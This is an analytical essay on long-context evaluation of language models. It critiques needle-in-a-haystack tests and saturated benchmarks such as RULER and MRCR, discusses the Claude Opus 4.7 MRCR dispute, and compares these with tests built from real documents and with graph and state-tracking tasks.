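| GPT-5.5 | – | 74.0 | CodingFleet |
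| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 | 73.8 | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (August 2026) | 66.3 | 55.5 | Meta |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 100.0 | 96.3 | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (by early September 2026) | 98.5 | 98.1 | Meta |

When GPT-6 Astra came out, Willison wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges with long context processing". The scores support this for the skill of finding a particular reply by its description and position and copying it out, but they are much weaker evidence for a broader claim. Once a model scores 100.0% on a test, that test can't show whether the next model is better.

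The scores in the last two rows are too close to rank. If each came from 100 right-or-wrong examples, the standard error of the difference between 96.3% and 98.1% would be about 2.3 points, more than the difference itself. OpenAI also states that its figures are the best results across reasoning-effort settings, and taking the best of several noisy runs raises a score. If a model's true rate were 96% at all five settings, the best of five 100-example runs would average about 2 points higher.

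Meta's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol match OpenAI's to the decimal, so Meta almost certainly copied them instead of running the model itself. This implies that Meta used the same eight-request test, although Meta's page labels it only "MRCR". The comparison between Muse Spark and Sol therefore mixes two companies' set-ups. Neither company gives a score for a Claude model, and OpenAI's table has no Gemini score.

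Muse Spark's improvement is harder to interpret. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, dates version 1.2 to 5 August, so the model's score on the longest inputs rose from 55.5% to 98.1% in about four weeks. Meta ran version 1.3 at its "max" reasoning setting and version 1.2 at "xhigh", so some of the gain may come from extra reasoning, and some may come from training on similar tasks. An outside tester could run both versions at the same setting, then change the form of the requests and see how much of the gain remains.

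Newer models do not always score higher. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 32.2%, while its predecessor scored 76%. Developers seem to have had less to announce about long context since September. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November, has headings for professional work, computer use, coding, cybersecurity and safety, but none for long context.

The top RULER scores are closer to the practical maximum than they look. LLM Stats lists scores for three models, which average 87.7%. The highest is 91.7%, for the open-weight Nemotron 3 Super from NVIDIA, which also publishes RULER. The question-answering tasks keep even strong models from averaging much above 97%, so Nemotron is probably within about 5 points of the practical maximum. The developers supplied all three scores, and nobody has verified them independently. A reader would also need the input length and the score for each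 kind of task before using these figures.

### The Hunyuan study

Saturation can mislead developers during training as well as readers of published scores. Liang and colleagues call this "deceptive saturation". They trained Hunyuan-A13B, a Tencent model with 80 billion parameters, on a further 200 billion tokens to extend its window from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. Its score on the sandwich needle was already close to the maximum after 20 billion tokens, and a team watching only that score might have stopped training then. The score stayed at 100% beyond 50 billion tokens.

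The researchers also measured perplexity on the words of the correct answer. They gave the model the filler, the needle, the question and the answer, and recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer token in turn. If the answer has *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*).

The perplexity of the correct answer equals 1 if the model is certain of every token, and rises as the probabilities fall. Suppose one version of a model gives every token of the answer a probability of 0.6 and a later version gives every token 0.95. If the model always writes the likeliest token, both versions write the correct answer and pass, but their perplexities are 1.67 and 1.05. Perplexity differs because it depends on how probable each correct token was, while the pass rate depends only on whether that token was the likeliest.

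Hunyuan's perplexity kept falling until 150 billion tokens. To see whether this mattered, the researchers briefly fine-tuned the model at successive points in training and tested each version on RULER's question-answering tasks, MRCR and LongBio, with inputs of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. The RULER score rose from 68.7 to a peak of 79.4 at 100 billion tokens, well after the needle score had stopped changing. This is the best evidence in the study that the needle score was misleading, because a score that stays at 100% cannot show improvement.

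Liang and colleagues put more weight on correlations with the later results. The minus signs below only mean that lower perplexity went with higher scores:

| Later test | Correlation with needle score | Correlation with perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| RULER question answering | 0.86 | −0.91 |
| MRCR | 0.89 | −0.92 |
| LongBio | 0.50 | −0.63 |

Perplexity has the higher correlation in every row, but the margins are small. The published significance values are consistent with six checkpoints per correlation. With six points, an observed correlation of 0.91 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.4 to 0.99, and neither LongBio correlation is statistically significant. Almost anything that improves steadily during training would also correlate with the later tests. Perplexity may also overstate later progress, since it kept falling for 50 billion tokens after RULER had peaked.

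A more useful experiment for testers varied the amount of text before the needle and kept the text after it at a fixed length, so that the needle stayed the same distance from the question. Before the extra training, perplexity rose as the earlier text grew, so the amount of filler caused trouble even when distance did not change. After the training, perplexity mostly stayed low. A tester can vary the filler in a pass-or-fail test in the same way, but if the test is saturated, a model would score 100% at every length.

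Perplexity has practical limits as a replacement. The tester needs the probabilities that the model assigns to a supplied answer, which are easy to get with open weights but often unavailable from a commercial service. It is also less suited to reasoning models, which may assign a low probability to the bare answer simply because they would normally write something else first. The study covers one model and inputs of up to 64,000 tokens.

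### Longer inputs

The obvious way to make a needle test harder is to lengthen the haystack, and context windows have grown enough to allow it. Mirendil (2026), an AI start-up, says its model Fern can take in up to 10 million tokens. 杨 (2026) puts this at about 23 megabytes of code, or nearly 500,000 lines, in a Chinese trade-press report, *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发*. According to the report, Mirendil used RULER to check that the long context basically worked and said it would publish full long-context results later.

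That seems the right role for RULER at such lengths, because length alone may add less difficulty than one would expect. In the simplified attention calculation, the lead that a needle's score needs over the filler's rises only from 13.8 to 16.1 when the text grows from a million tokens to 10 million. The calculation doesn't predict that Fern will do well, because real models can fail for other reasons at lengths they rarely saw in training. But a model that has learned to pick out a conspicuous sentence may still do so in a longer text.

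Very long haystacks are also awkward to build and run:

- Filling 10 million tokens with prose would take about 30 novels as long as *Moby-Dick*. A tester who repeats the same text instead makes the needle more conspicuous.
- A haystack made entirely of distractors, at 15 to 20 tokens each, would need roughly 500,000 to 670,000 different keys. A list of common English words can't supply that many, so the keys would have to be random strings.
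- At $10 per million tokens, each call costs $100, and 20 trials at each of five depths cost $10,000 for a single length.

Few models accept such inputs, so the results would mostly show how one model's performance declines with length and would be of little use for ranking it against others.

### Harder settings and fewer tasks

Making the task harder takes less compute than adding text. A tester can ask for many items from one haystack and count only complete replies as correct. If a model finds each item 99% of the time and its misses are independent, it completes a list of 25 items 78% of the time, while a model that finds each item 99.9% of the time completes it 98% of the time. Telling those two models apart with single questions would take hundreds of trials.

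More identical requests would make MRCR harder too. Raising the number from 8 to 32 would lower the score for a random pick from 12.5% to about 3%, but it would also make counting a larger part of the task. Hsieh and colleagues chose RULER's settings so that most models did well at 4,000 tokens, and the same rule works for MRCR. If a model already fails the harder setting on a short input, the added room for improvement is in general ability, and the test has become less informative about length.

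A suite can also drop the tasks that every model passes. For HELM Long Context, Mai and Attia looked for tests that were recent, relevant and long, and note that recent models had not yet saturated many of those they picked. Their five tasks include only two of RULER's 13, both question-answering, and leave out all eight retrieval tasks, both word-counting tasks and variable tracking. The others are MRCR and two tasks from ∞Bench, a suite of English and Chinese tests that average about 200,000 tokens. In the two ∞Bench tasks, the model answers multiple-choice questions about the plot of a novel or summarises the plot. ∞Bench replaces the main characters' names to make it harder for models to rely on memory.

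Dropping saturated tasks from an average makes differences between models easier to see. Suppose two models get everything right on RULER except its two question-answering tasks, where one scores 60% and the other 80%. Their averages over all 13 tasks are 93.8% and 96.9%, a gap of about 3 points, while the gap on the question-answering tasks alone is 20 points.

Scores can stay low even when models have little room left to improve. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.9% on RULER's question answering at only 4,000 tokens, so length does not explain all the points a model loses at 128,000. HELM's summarisation task uses ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the same order in the model's summary. Two good summaries of a novel will use different words, so no model will come near 100%, and the test will seem unsaturated however good the summaries become. HELM's scores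 would be easier to interpret next to scores on short versions of the same tasks.

Mai and Attia capped each input at 128,000 words, which kept the comparison fair because every input fitted every model. But the smallest context window among their ten models was 300,000 tokens, so the cap left much of the larger windows untested.

Removing any task from a suite means the new average can't be compared with the old one. A developer can report the removed tasks in a separate column, where a sudden fall in scores would still be visible.

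### Where easy tests still work

Small models, new architectures and methods that save memory often fail tests that leading models pass, so an easy test is still the cheapest way to find a serious fault in them. Magic, which was developing a model with a window of 100 million tokens, reports in *100M Token Context Windows* (2024) that training small models on hashes (random-looking strings) and testing them on these "toy tasks" was useful for its research on model design. Training a full-size model for every design idea would cost far too much, and a small model that cannot follow random strings has probably lost information that a larger version would lose too.

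Memory use is a major reason to try new designs. Magic calculates that running Llama 3.1 405B with a window of 100 million tokens would take 638 NVIDIA H100 processors per user just to store the cache that attention reads from. Compression methods shrink that cache by discarding or merging some of it, and a needle test checks whether they discarded information needed to answer the question.

In experiments by Seeger and colleagues, even RULER's standard variable tracking, which a model can pass without following any links, clearly separated three rules for what a limited cache should discard. The rule that kept mostly the end of the text did well on word counting but rarely found the needle in the single-needle task, so a tester who had dropped that task as too easy would have missed the fault.

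An easy test can also catch mistakes before an expensive run. Twenty single-needle trials at 32,000 tokens cost about $6 at $10 per million tokens. If a model that normally gets all 20 right misses several after a change to the tokenizer, the chat template or the serving software, the tester should look for a fault in the change before paying for longer inputs.

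## Checking scores against work on real documents

Hsieh and colleagues could not check RULER's stand-in tasks against work on real documents, so they describe the suite as a convenient check on a model's behaviour and advise against preferring it to more realistic tests. They give the example of NoCha, which Marzena Karpinska and colleagues built in 2024 from questions about whole novels. Other researchers have since compared scores on synthetic and applied tasks, which gives evidence on whether a model that scores high with planted facts is likely to succeed on real documents, and whether one that scores low is likely to fail.

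### How well synthetic scores predict applied ones

The main evidence comes from *HELMET*, a test suite from Princeton University and Intel that is separate from HELM Long Context. *HELMET* tested 59 models on seven kinds of task at five input lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. One kind, synthetic recall, combines three of RULER's harder retrieval tasks with looking up a key in a long list. The other six are closer to what people use models for.

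In one of these, the model answers trivia questions from Wikipedia passages. One passage contains the answer, and the rest are filler that a search program returned for the same question but that doesn't contain the answer. This filler is on the same subject as the question, so it distracts a model more than Graham's essays do.

The researchers then ranked 35 chat models on each task at 128,000 tokens and calculated Spearman's correlation between the rankings. It equals 1 when the models rank in the same order on two tasks and is near 0 when the orders are unrelated.

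| Applied task | Plain needle test | RULER average | HELMET's recall tasks | Questions over retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning labels from many examples | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Answering with citations | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Ranking passages by relevance | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Questions about a long document | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Summarising | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
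| Average | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

*HELMET* concludes that simple synthetic tasks predict applied performance poorly, since none has an average correlation above 0.8 with the applied tasks. This seems too harsh, because the passage questions it recommends average only 0.776, against 0.774 for the recall tasks. The comparison somewhat favors the recall tasks, which the researchers chose partly because they correlated well with the applied ones. Passage questions are clearly better only at predicting performance on questions about long documents, which is also a question-answering task.

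With 35 models, an observed correlation of 0.75 is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from roughly 0.55 to 0.87, so the ranking of the predictors is also uncertain.

The mixture of models probably raises all of these correlations. Some of the 35 models collapse at 128,000 tokens and others were among the best available in 2024, and almost any test can tell those groups apart. The scores are much less helpful for choosing between two strong models. On the plain needle test, most models scored close to either 100% or zero, so the scores within each group are too similar to rank the models well.

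Scores on the applied tasks don't correlate closely with one another either. The correlation between answering with citations and learning labels is only 0.34, so no single test could predict both well.

### Whether passing is necessary

People who defend needle tests often argue that passing them is necessary but not sufficient for work on long documents. Chroma makes part of this argument when it describes the ability that the original test measures as narrow. Some of the 2024 results in *HELMET* allow a check on both halves of the claim. All scores in the table are for 128,000 tokens:

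| Model | Plain needle test | Questions over retrieved passages | Ranking passages | Answering with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 70.2 | 50.0 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 | 59.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 100.0 | 57.3 | 14.6 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0 | 47.4 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2 | 71.1 | 59.7 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2 57B | 36.0 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

The results clearly support the "not sufficient" half of the claim. Four models found every needle, but three of them could hardly answer with citations. Length was a large part of the problem. Llama 3.1 8B's citation score fell from 36.3% at 8,000 tokens to 2.9% at 128,000, while its needle score stayed at 100%.

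The claim that a good needle score is necessary for doing well on other long-context tasks is less well supported. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 57B both found the needle only 36% of the time. Qwen2 57B also failed almost everything else, but Gemini had the best scores in the table for passage questions and ranking. Gemini could evidently find facts in long inputs, as its near-perfect retrieval scores on RULER also suggest, so its low needle score probably came from formatting or from refusals like those the Jamba Team encountered.

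A model can also do poorly at retrieval and still do well on a task that doesn't depend on any particular passage. Mistral Nemo scored 14.6% on the recall tasks at 128,000 tokens and 84.0% on learning labels from examples. The labelling prompt contains very many examples, so a model that uses only some of them can still work out the labels.

The evidence supports the claim better for tasks where an answer depends on a few specific passages. Of 22 models with detailed results, four scored below 25% on the recall tasks at 128,000 tokens. None of the four scored above 3.3% on citations or 6.6% on ranking. On questions about long documents, they scored between 22.5% and 27.5%, and 17 of the other 18 models scored higher.

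A low needle score is a good reason to expect a model to fail on real documents if the work depends on facts that appear only once in the text and the tester has ruled out refusals and formatting as the cause of the low score. This applies to finding a contract's termination date, which usually appears only once, but not to judging the general mood of a thousand customer reviews.

### The dispute over Claude Opus 4.7

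In April 2026, a large drop on a multi-needle test raised the same question about a leading model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), the company showed it beating Opus 4.6 on several important benchmarks. On MRCR, however, it did far worse. The figures below are for the version with eight identical requests:

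| Input length | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 tokens | 91.9% | 59.2% |
| 1 million tokens | 78.3% | 32.2% |

GPT-5.4 scored 79.3% at the shorter length, so Opus 4.7 had fallen behind a competitor as well as its predecessor. (The figure of 76% that *Long Context Benchmarks* gave for Opus 4.6 at a million tokens is slightly lower than the 78.3% here.)

Critics took the drop at face value. devtake's *Claude Opus 4.7 is here, and the long-context benchmarks got worse* relayed a warning from the analyst firm Constellation Research about software that retrieves documents and passes them to the model. The article also calls MRCR Anthropic's own test, but OpenAI released the public version.

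Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on X that the company had kept MRCR in the system card (the technical report published with a model) for "scientific honesty" but had been phasing the test out. One reason was that MRCR works by "stacking distractors to trick the model", which Cherny said is not how people use long context. The other was that Anthropic cares more about applied ability than about finding needles. Cherny said the company would report GraphWalks, a test of following links through a network, for future models, and that Opus 4.7 had done very well on long-context code in internal use.

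A company invites suspicion when it drops a test just after doing badly on it. Cherny says Anthropic had already left MRCR out of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, announced the week before, which makes the timing look slightly better. But Anthropic may have known Opus 4.7's results by then.

Cherny's argument about distractors is weaker. Similar items are common in real long inputs. A contract file may contain six drafts of the same clause, and a long programming session may contain several versions of the same function, of which only the last is current. *HELMET* also found that scores on RULER's task with distractors correlated more strongly with performance on questions about novels (0.81) than scores on the plain needle test did (0.63). That comparison used older models and didn't include MRCR, and Cherny could fairly say that few users ask for the sixth of eight identical requests.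 Still, the result suggests that distractors make a test more relevant to real reading.

A better defence of Opus 4.7 is that Opus 4.6 may have reasoned more before answering. thezvi suggests in *Opus 4.7 Part 2* that Opus 4.6 reached its score with a very large thinking budget, a setting that limits how many tokens a model can use for reasoning. Opus 4.7 doesn't support a fixed budget and sets its own amount of reasoning. Extra reasoning should help on MRCR, because a model can list the matching requests and count them before it copies one out. If this is right, people who used Opus 4.6 with a smaller budget never had a model that scored 91.9%, and they may have lost much less than 33 points by switching to Opus 4.7. Running Opus 4.6 on MRCR with several smaller budgets would test the explanation.

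The new tokenizer probably explains little of the 33-point drop. Anthropic says the same text can take up to 1.35 times as many tokens with Opus 4.7, so a 256,000-token input could have grown to about 346,000. But Opus 4.6 still scored 78.3% at a million tokens, so an increase of that size would probably not have lowered its score that much.

Evidence about other long-context work mostly favours Opus 4.7, but much of it is weak. Anthropic quotes Databricks, a data company, as finding that Opus 4.7 made 21% fewer errors than Opus 4.6 on OfficeQA Pro, a test of reasoning over documents. Another customer said Opus 4.7 had the most consistent long-context performance of any model it had tested. Anthropic chose these quotations for a product launch, and it revised its OfficeQA Pro graph in May.

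thezvi quotes one user who found that Opus 4.7 stayed on track in programming sessions of 400,000 to 500,000 tokens. Another said it was the first model to consistently understand an unpublished 160-kilobyte story, but that is only about 40,000 tokens, far below the lengths in dispute. Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than Opus 4.6 on DeepSearchQA, a test of finding information in several steps.

The drop on MRCR probably reflected a real loss for anyone who needed a model to tell many near-identical items apart, but was probably a poor guide to how performance changed on most other work. A team comparing contract drafts had good reason to test before switching, while a team asking questions about one annual report had less to worry about.

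### Tests built from real documents

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *WildTrace* that planted facts may stand out from the surrounding text. They started instead from 214 existing documents, which were technical incident reports and little-known novels in English and Chinese. They searched each document for related facts that its writer had scattered through it, then wrote a question that required combining them. They tested Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 but not Opus 4.7.

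One question requires the model to compare two episodes from a literary work of about 950,000 tokens. In both, missing letters make an innocent person look guilty. In the first, about 9% of the way through, an aunt burns the letters on purpose. In the second, at about 80%, a husband's letters go astray and a marriage certificate eventually clears his wife. Gemini 3.1 Pro explained the difference and scored 96.7%. Qwen3.7-Plus merged the two into one general misunderstanding and scored 36.7%. Its answer was on the right topic, so a test that checked only for retrieval might have passed it.

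Chen and colleagues kept 481 of 3,506 candidate questions. They removed those that models could answer without the document (38% of the pool) and those that needed only a single passage. Three models grade each answer against a list of required points, and the score is the average credit.

The table compares some of the results with the MRCR scores for inputs of up to a million tokens:

| Model | WildTrace | MRCR, eight identical requests |
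|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.3 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.6 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.0 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.2 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2 | 36.6 |

Only three models have scores on both MRCR and WildTrace, which uses real documents, so the comparison can't establish a pattern. GPT-5.4 scored lowest of the three on both tests, but MRCR greatly exaggerated the gap. GPT-5.4's MRCR score was less than half of Opus 4.6's, while its WildTrace score was only 7 points lower. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 are too close on WildTrace to rank, since each score has a margin of error of almost 3 points.

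Scores depended heavily on the kind of reasoning required. Averaged over all 18 systems, they were about 70% on questions that ask for the one thing meeting several scattered conditions, which resembles a multi-needle search, and 49% on questions about what would have happened if some event had gone differently. Most systems also scored lower on the longest documents than on the shortest, but the leading ones declined gradually.

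MiniMax-M2.7 came last on WildTrace with 28.9%, partly because it received zero for any document too long for its window. The graders see only the question, the list of points and the answer, so they can't credit a good point that the question writers missed. Developers have since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, so 75.3% is probably no longer the best score a model can get.

*LooGLE v2* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on documents from real work. Its 1,934 questions cover US court cases, company annual reports, records of computer games and code repositories, with texts from 16,000 to 2 million tokens long. GPT-4.1 scored highest of the ten models in the main comparison, at 59.2%, followed by o3-mini at 43.2%.

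On the finance questions, GPT-4.1 scored 90% when it had to find figures in an annual report and put them into a given formula, but 48% when it had to analyse how such figures changed over time. Qwen2.5-7B-1M, a small open-weight model, scored 84% and 31% on the same two tasks. Reporting only the first task would make the small model look nearly as good as GPT-4.1 and hide how often both models failed at the second.

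### What a human score means

*LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do on the same questions it uses to test language models. It has 503 four-option multiple-choice questions about documents of 8,000 to 2 million words, including legal texts, financial reports, detective novels, code and tables. Ninety-seven people who had or were studying for degrees from leading universities supplied documents they had read or used themselves and wrote questions about them.

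Each question then went through two filters. The writer had to revise it if three small models all answered it correctly, or if a human expert using a search tool then answered it correctly within three minutes.

The experts answered 53.7% correctly. The best model scored 50.1% when it answered directly, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%. Bai and colleagues say o1-preview surpassed the experts, but with 503 questions each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 4-point gap may be due to chance.

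The human score also mostly measures searching and skimming under time pressure, not careful reading. The documents average 104,000 words, which would take about seven hours to read at 250 words a minute, but the experts could give up after 15 minutes. They scored 22% on questions that combined several academic papers, below the 25% expected from random guessing, probably because "I don't know" answers counted as wrong. They scored 89% on questions about conversations between a user and an assistant.

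The filters also affect the comparison between models and people. Sending back questions that people answered quickly lowers the human score, and sending back those that three models answered correctly lowers the scores of similar models. If a newer model beats the human baseline on LongBench v2, it has outperformed hurried experts on questions chosen to be hard to answer quickly. That is weak evidence that it would outperform a lawyer who has a week to read the file.

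The researchers also checked 70 of the questions by hand and found the answers to 68 fully correct. With about 3% of the reference answers wrong, a perfect reader would score around 97%, so a model that scores in the mid-90s has little room left to improve on the test.

### Where planted facts still have the advantage

Testers originally planted facts to control length and position and to guard against memorised answers. Tests on real documents show how much testers lose without these advantages.

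Models can answer some questions about published books from memory, without using the supplied text. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 40 out-of-copyright novels of various lengths. Each model had to summarise the plot, give every character's last known location, and estimate how much time passes in the story. When the models were given only the title and author, the average summary score fell by only about a third, and the time estimates were as good as with the book, so the time task can't show that a model read anything. The location scores fell to near zero, so those answers did depend on the text.

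The researchers had no correct answers from human readers, so they compared each model's answer for the whole novel with its own answers for the separate chapters. This measures consistency, so a model isn't penalized for making the same mistake both times. They conclude that no model kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens, but GPT-4.1's summary scores don't fit that conclusion, at 0.80 for the shortest novels and 0.82 for the longest.

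DeepSeek V3's summary score fell from 0.69 to 0.30 once the novels exceeded 128,000 tokens. The cause may be a limit on input length. Hamilton and colleagues list a window of a million tokens for the model, while He and colleagues list 64,000. A tester could plant a fact at several depths to see where the model stopped receiving the text.

Real documents also make it hard to isolate the effect of length. He and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse beyond 128,000 tokens, but they acknowledge that average length differs between tasks. The longer inputs may have come with harder questions. The researchers also cut out the middle of the document for models with small context windows, which removes some of the evidence.

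Cutting documents to length can even make longer inputs look easier. *HELMET* shortens novels by removing text from the end, which may contain the answer. GPT-4o's score on questions about long documents rose from 41.8% at 8,000 tokens to 59.3% at 128,000, almost certainly because the longer versions included more of the book.

A generated test avoids these problems, and it can be more complex than finding a sentence. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates an agent that tries to identify a hidden character from the Pokémon games by searching a database, guessing and receiving feedback. The logs run from 32,000 to 4 million tokens, and a program works out the correct answers.

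The researchers then replaced every name and attribute with a code such as "Item_84" and kept the logic unchanged. GPT-4.1 had scored about 30–40% on shorter logs when working out the hidden character from the whole log. With the codes, nearly all models' scores fell to almost zero. Fang and colleagues conclude that the models had relied on prior knowledge of Pokémon. That is plausible, though meaningless codes may also be harder to keep apart than names. Testers can't easily run this experiment on a court case or a novel, because replacing all the meaningful words would destroy the document.

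The best model in this test, Grok 4.1, stayed above 50% at 2 million tokens, while GPT-4.1 fell below 30% at a million. Simulated game logs are not real documents, so these scores raise the same doubt as RULER's. But they show that a controlled test can distinguish between models that score perfectly on single-needle tests.

### A check on the tester's own documents

Published tests cover particular kinds of document, and Chen and colleagues note that theirs leaves out legal, medical, scientific and business texts. A tester with a specific use in mind can learn more from a small set of questions about documents of that kind, especially after running each question in three ways:

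- With no document, to find the questions that a model can answer from memory or by guessing.
- With only the relevant passages, to find those it can't answer even when the search is done for it.
- With the full document.

Suppose a model correctly answers 6 of 60 questions with no document, 54 with the relevant passages and 45 with the full text. The tester should replace the six questions it answered without the document. The drop from 54 to 45 is the combined effect of the text's length and the need to search it. The six questions the model missed even with the relevant passages were missed for reasons unrelated to long context.

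When comparing two models, the tester should look at the questions on which they disagree. If they disagree on 12 of the 60 and one model wins nine of those, 12 fair coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. Sixty questions can therefore be enough to detect a large difference between models, but not a small one.

The tester can also plant one fact in each document, written in the document's own style, and ask about it in a separate call. The needle score and the score on real questions then come from the same documents. If the model fails the real questions mainly in documents where it also misses the planted fact, the needle test is a useful warning for this kind of work. If it finds nearly every planted fact and still fails many real questions, a higher needle score from another model would be little reason to switch.

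## Choosing tests that demand more than retrieval

Questions about real files can show that a model fails at a task, but they rarely isolate the skill it lacks. To isolate that skill, a tester needs controlled tests in which the answer depends on many parts of the text or on the order of events. A program can generate these as easily as needle tests. A short program could also solve most of them, so the tester has to turn off code and search tools to measure the model's own reading.

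### Following links through a graph

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links, called edges. In OpenAI's GraphWalks, which Boris Cherny said Anthropic would report for future models, a list of one-way edges fills the context. One kind of question asks for a node's parents, meaning every node with an edge leading to it. The other asks for a breadth-first search, which moves outward from a starting node one step at a time. The model must return the nodes that the search first reaches at exactly the requested step. Take these five edges:

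- A → B
- A → C
- B → D
- C → E
- E → B

From A, the first step reaches B and C, and the second reaches D and E. The third step reaches nothing new, because D has no outgoing edge and E leads back to B. The correct answer for three steps is therefore an empty set, and a model that doesn't keep track of visited nodes will answer B.

A model can identify B's parents, A and E, by finding every edge that ends in B, which is close to a multi-needle test. Searching outward from A is harder because each step determines which edges to look for next. If "C → E" comes before "A → C" in the list, nothing yet shows that "C → E" is relevant when the model reads it.

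The score is F1, so extra nodes lower it. A model that misreads the two-step question and returns every node within two steps (B, C, D and E) gets 0.67, so a model could make this mistake every time and still have a respectable average.

NVIDIA modified OpenAI's original grading, according to *Long-context*, the documentation for its evaluation package, which links to a discussion of the changes. Any F1 grader needs a special rule for when the correct answer is empty, because the share of expected nodes found is then zero divided by zero. A program that turns this into a score of zero will mark a correct "none" as wrong. Before a long run, a tester should check the grader on a few replies with known scores, including an empty one. A published GraphWalks score should also name the grader, since two companies may have marked the same replies differently.

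Few real inputs consist entirely of graph edges. Longer edge lists may also have larger answers, so a tester measuring the effect of length should keep the number of steps and the size of the answer constant.

Cao, Zou and Wang (2025), in *SYNC*, used graphs in a different way. They hid a small graph in filler and asked three questions about the same text: which nodes a given node leads to, what the shortest path between two nodes is, and what the longest path in the whole graph is. Because the text stays the same, a lower score on the second question must come from the question itself. They did the same with dictionaries between invented languages. The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers at 128,000 tokens:

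| Question | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes that one node leads to | 96.0 | 88.0 |
| Shortest path between two nodes | 70.7 | 71.3 |
| Longest path in the graph | 2.7 | 26.7 |
| Translation with one dictionary | 69.3 | 80.0 |
| Translation through several dictionaries | 51.3 | 27.3 |
| Three words whose translations start with the most different letters | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At the same length, GPT-4o scored 99.8% on RULER's variable tracking and 99.5% on its task with several values under one key. Gemini scored 100% and 87.8% on the same two tasks, respectively. These scores fit the earlier argument that RULER's standard setting requires little tracing. In SYNC, following links was clearly harder than looking them up.

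The longest-path question, however, is a weak test of reading. The graphs have 10 to 20 nodes, and each pair of nodes has a 15% chance of being joined by an edge, so even the largest graphs contain only about 29 edges on average. Once a model has found them, it still has to solve a puzzle that would be difficult even on a short input. At 64,000 tokens, about half of GPT-4o's answers to this question were real paths that were too short. The last translation question was almost uninformative, because no model scored above 2% at any length.

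Cao, Zou and Wang also argue that the shortest-path question predicts performance on realistic tasks better than other synthetic tests do. Its average correlation was 0.57, compared with 0.56 for RULER's several-values task, but this difference is not meaningful with only 14 models. Developers have since replaced those models, but the code for generating the data is public.

### Tracking values that change

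In most of the tests so far, a fact stays true once the text has stated it. Ai2's *StateBench* (2026), which the research institute announced on 3 November, tests whether a model can keep up with facts that change. Ai2 gives the example of a mystery novel in which John gives Mary the knife just before a murder. The paper behind the test, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), divides updates into four kinds:

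| Kind of update | Name in the paper | Example | What the final value of x depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | R-trivial | x = 4, never changed | The only value x receives |
| New value | Aperiodic | x = 4, later x = 2 | The last assignment to x |
| Change to the old value | Soluble | x = x + 5 | The last new value and every change after it |
| Exchange | General finite | x and y swap values | The history of x and of every variable it swapped with |

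A model can answer the first two kinds by finding one statement. The second is harder because earlier values act as distractors, but the model can ignore everything before the last assignment.

When variables swap values, a model cannot find a variable's final value from the last statement about it alone. Suppose A is 5, B is 8 and C is 2, and the text then describes three swaps: A with B, B with C, and A with C. The final values are A = 5, B = 2 and C = 8. The last swap gives A the value that C held at that moment, so the model must know what that value was. A model that misses the first swap but carries out the other two correctly will end with A = 8 and C = 5.

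The researchers measured this difference by counting the steps at which changing a value could change the final result. In the median sample, about 8% of steps mattered for the first two kinds of update and about 75% for the other two. If 750 steps matter and a model gets each one right 99.9% of the time, it will get all of them right 47% of the time.

To build a sample, the researchers write a sequence that mixes exchanges with assignments of new values. They make easier versions by replacing each exchange with an equivalent addition or with the value it would have copied. In the easiest version, every assignment repeats the variable's starting value. All four versions have the same number of variables (2 to 16) and the same update positions, so a drop in score between versions comes from the kind of update. Samples contain up to 64,000 updates. Each comes with one correct and four incorrect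 final states, so a tester can use multiple choice or ask for the final values.

The researchers asked Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to write out the final state. All four did well on fixed and new values. On the two harder kinds, they fell to chance once inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, a small fraction of the million-token windows that are now common.

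That result is easy to overinterpret, because StateBench gets longer mainly by adding updates. The median sample has 49 updates and about 25 tokens per update, so an input of 10,000 to 64,000 tokens contains several hundred to a few thousand updates. A contract with eight amendments is a much smaller tracking problem, even if the file around it is longer. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), which evaluates memory systems for AI agents, treats the length of the update history and the amount of distracting text as separate variables. A tester should do the same by running one set of samples with more updates and another with the same updates spread through more filler.

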